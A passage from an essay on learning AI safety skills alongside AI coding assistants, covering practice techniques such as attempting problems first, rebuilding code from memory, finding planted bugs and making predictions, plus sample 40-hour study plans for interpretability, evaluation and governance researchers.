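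The one-month limit matters most to people studying alone. ARENA's four teaching weeks contain about 20 days of material, so someone who covers one day of it a week would wait nearly five months to start a project. The proposal to replace ARENA's exercises with research sprints comes from a similar worry about delay.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, from a team that mentors MATS fellows, lists the AI code editor Cursor alongside ordinary tools such as pair-programming software. The team also distinguishes quick sprints, which test whether an idea is worth pursuing, from extended projects. Learners could sensibly borrow this distinction, because an error in a throwaway script wastes an afternoon, while an error in code that a whole project depends on can waste months.

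Howard and Whitaker teach an approach between Stanford's rules and full delegation. Their course runs on Solveit, a platform where a person and a model work on the same document. The learner still works in fast.ai's small, checked steps but, as Howard describes it, might write a line or two and then have the model suggest the next piece.

For attention, the learner might start with a four-token text, write the line that multiplies queries by keys, and print the resulting 4 × 4 array of scores. The AI model suggests the mask. The learner prints the array again and checks that every score above the diagonal is minus infinity. After the softmax, they check that each row adds up to 1. The AI model may have written half of the code, but the learner never has more than two untested lines.

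Solveit's slogan is "Don't outsource your thinking to AI", and its makers want the learner to choose the direction. According to *Course Details*, the October 2025 course had ten lessons, on subjects from coding puzzles to fast array programming and websites. Whitaker says demand for the original trial was so high that he and Howard closed sign-ups after a day. This suggests that the method is appealing, but it doesn't measure how much people learn. There is slightly better evidence for Decomposition Box, a similar tool in which a learner and a model build up a solution in steps. In a study of 24 people that Mayr describes, participants learned more with it than under a baseline condition.

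### Five ways to practise

The simplest technique is to attempt a problem before asking for help. The learner closes the assistant, reads what the function should do and writes something that runs. If a test fails, they write down what they expected, what happened and their best guess at the cause, then ask about the guess. Duke University's *Brain First Principles* has a similar study template, in which students explain a topic in their own words and ask what they got right and what they missed.

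Suppose the attention weights for "cat" add up to 0.91 instead of 1. If the learner asks the assistant whether masking after the softmax could be the cause, they will learn that it could but still have to make the repair themselves, whereas asking it to fix the function will get them finished code.

An experiment by Sankaranarayanan, which Mayr reports, supports part of this technique. Without using AI, three groups of 26 beginners had to find and fix a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Eighteen succeeded in the group that had worked without AI earlier, 16 in the group that had been allowed to use AI only when they could explain their intentions, and six in the group that had had unrestricted access. The difference between 18 and 16 could easily be chance, but the drop to six is hard to explain that way. The experiment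 tested only one bug, in a different kind of program, and the group with restricted access had to explain their plans, which isn't quite the same as trying the code first.

Learners can also tell the assistant at the start to explain ideas, ask questions and comment on their work, but not to write the exercise code for them. The University of San Francisco's *Claude Code Resources* includes such an instruction for students who want to use Claude Code as a tutor. It tells the agent to answer a request for code with a question, such as which data structure would suit the problem and why. Using a chat window in the browser is a cruder safeguard, but it works because the model can't edit the learner's file.

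Experiments support steering learners in this way, though the gains over unrestricted use were mostly small. A tutor that withheld answers did poorly at Tsinghua when students had nowhere to run code beside it, so it makes sense to keep the notebook and its tests open during the conversation. After two rounds of hints without progress, the learner could look at the one line they need in a reference solution, close it, and write the line themselves. The two-round limit is a guess, but some limit could have helped the Sydney student whose tutor went in circles.

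Rebuilding code from a blank file shows what the learner remembers. A week after finishing attention, a learner can rewrite it using only PyTorch's documentation, copy the old version's weights into the new one, and check that both give the same output for the same input. The places where they got stuck show what to study next. Forgetting why the code divides the scores by 8 matters much more than forgetting the name of an array command. Thomas did something similar when he rebuilt GPT-2 from his own notes. General research on memory supports recalling material after a gap over rereading it, but there seem to be no experiments on rebuilding neural networks.

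To practise finding errors, the learner gives an agent a working program and asks it to make a copy with one silent error and record the answer in a separate file. The learner then has 30 minutes to find the error without comparing the two versions line by line. It is best to start by running the program and writing down which number looks wrong, because a problem in an agent's code would first show up that way in a real project. The agent should leave about one copy in three unchanged, so that the learner has to decide whether to look for an error.

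Nobody seems to have tested whether finding planted bugs teaches people to debug neural networks. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's trial provide indirect support for the exercise. An AI agent is very useful for planting the bugs, since people can't easily hide a bug from themselves.

The last technique is to make predictions before running anything. The learner writes down the expected shape of each new array and the expected starting loss. A model that chooses among 65 characters should start with a loss near 4.2, the natural logarithm of 65, and a learner whose model starts at 9 should explain the difference before training. The learner can also predict the effects of changes, such as whether halving the number of heads in GPT-2 small would change its parameter count.

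This is the basis of the quizzes at UT Austin and of Karpathy's advice to check the starting loss, but the evidence for it is teachers' and researchers' experience, not a trial. It takes a minute or two per run, so a learner wastes little time if it doesn't help.

### Forty hours for three people

Forty hours is about six days at ARENA, where participants program in pairs for six to seven hours a day, according to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. The post adds that people are likely to be slower alone. The blog post *ARENA learning experience* lists one learner's times: 2 hours for backpropagation, 3 for the transformer and 5 for the introduction to interpretability, with several parts left out.

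The plans below are illustrations with estimated hours, and they allow more time than the blogger took. They assume that the future interpretability researcher and the future evaluator can already program in Python, and that the governance researcher can't.

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes by hand | Backpropagation engine (3), GPT-2 (10), first activation experiment (6), attention again from a blank file (2) | Text-sampling loop (4), test tasks and scoring code (10), margins of error (2), write-up (4) | Gradient descent in a spreadsheet (2), policy memo (6) |
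| Delegates to an agent, then checks | Installation (1), most code for a small project (14) | Isolated machines for the tests, log processing, graphs (6) | Training a small language model at several sizes (6) |
| Reads or investigates | Planted bugs (4) | Videos on transformers (2), transcripts (8), planted faults in an evaluation (4) | Videos (2), transcripts (6), AI companies' safety documents (8), how government works (10) |
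| Skips | PPO, image networks, programming graphics chips | Backpropagation engine, GPT-2, PPO | All neural-network code |

The interpretability researcher spends the most time on hand-written network code, because their experiments change the numbers inside a transformer. *New ARENA material*, which announces eight newer exercise sets, recommends the transformer chapter as preparation for all of them and the introduction to interpretability for some. The sets have no other dependencies, so the researcher can reasonably skip image networks at first. The engine gets only three hours because one careful build is enough to learn why gradients add up. The ten hours for GPT-2 include loading the published parameters and comparing all 50,257 scores.

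In the project, an agent can write the plotting code and generate prompts, but the learner should write the few lines that overwrite activations, since those lines carry out the experiment. Suppose the agent produces 50 pairs of prompts about landmarks, and in some pairs the two prompts have different numbers of tokens. Code that overwrites "the fifth token" will change the wrong word in those pairs, and the program will still produce a believable graph. One line of code that prints the token counts would reveal the mismatch, but the learner will only think to write it if they know that token positions matter.

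The evaluator writes the scoring code by hand because that code determines what counts as success. An agent can build the isolated machines, since faults there usually show up in the transcripts, and the evaluator can read 60 transcripts in eight hours at eight minutes each. The evaluator spends four hours on the sampling loop, which chooses each token a model writes, because evaluators have to set its options even when they only see a company's public interface. The best-known option is temperature, which divides the tokens' scores before the softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Changing the temperature may therefore change how often a model passes a test, even though its skill is the same.

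The evaluator should also calculate a margin of error at least once without help. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks has a true success rate between about 30 and 50 per cent, so another model that completes 46 isn't clearly better. An evaluator who later wants to work on models' internals should add GPT-2 from the interpretability plan and put off the write-up and some of the tasks.

The governance researcher writes no Python. In two hours with the formula w × x + b in a spreadsheet, they can see a loss fall and understand that training means adjusting numbers. They then have an agent train the same small model at three sizes, first guessing which will have the lowest loss on new text and what will happen if the training text is cut to a tenth of its length. They will sometimes be wrong, which is useful experience for someone who will have to judge confident forecasts. By reading the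 transcripts, they learn how a published score can hide broken runs.

The governance researcher spends their largest block of time, ten hours, on how government works, knowledge that the people MATS interviewed found scarce. They write the memo themselves, perhaps about internal deployment, and a friend with technical training questions them about it, as Bhutta and Wand may do with their students. If they can't answer, they should go back to the company documents, but they still don't need to write a neural network.
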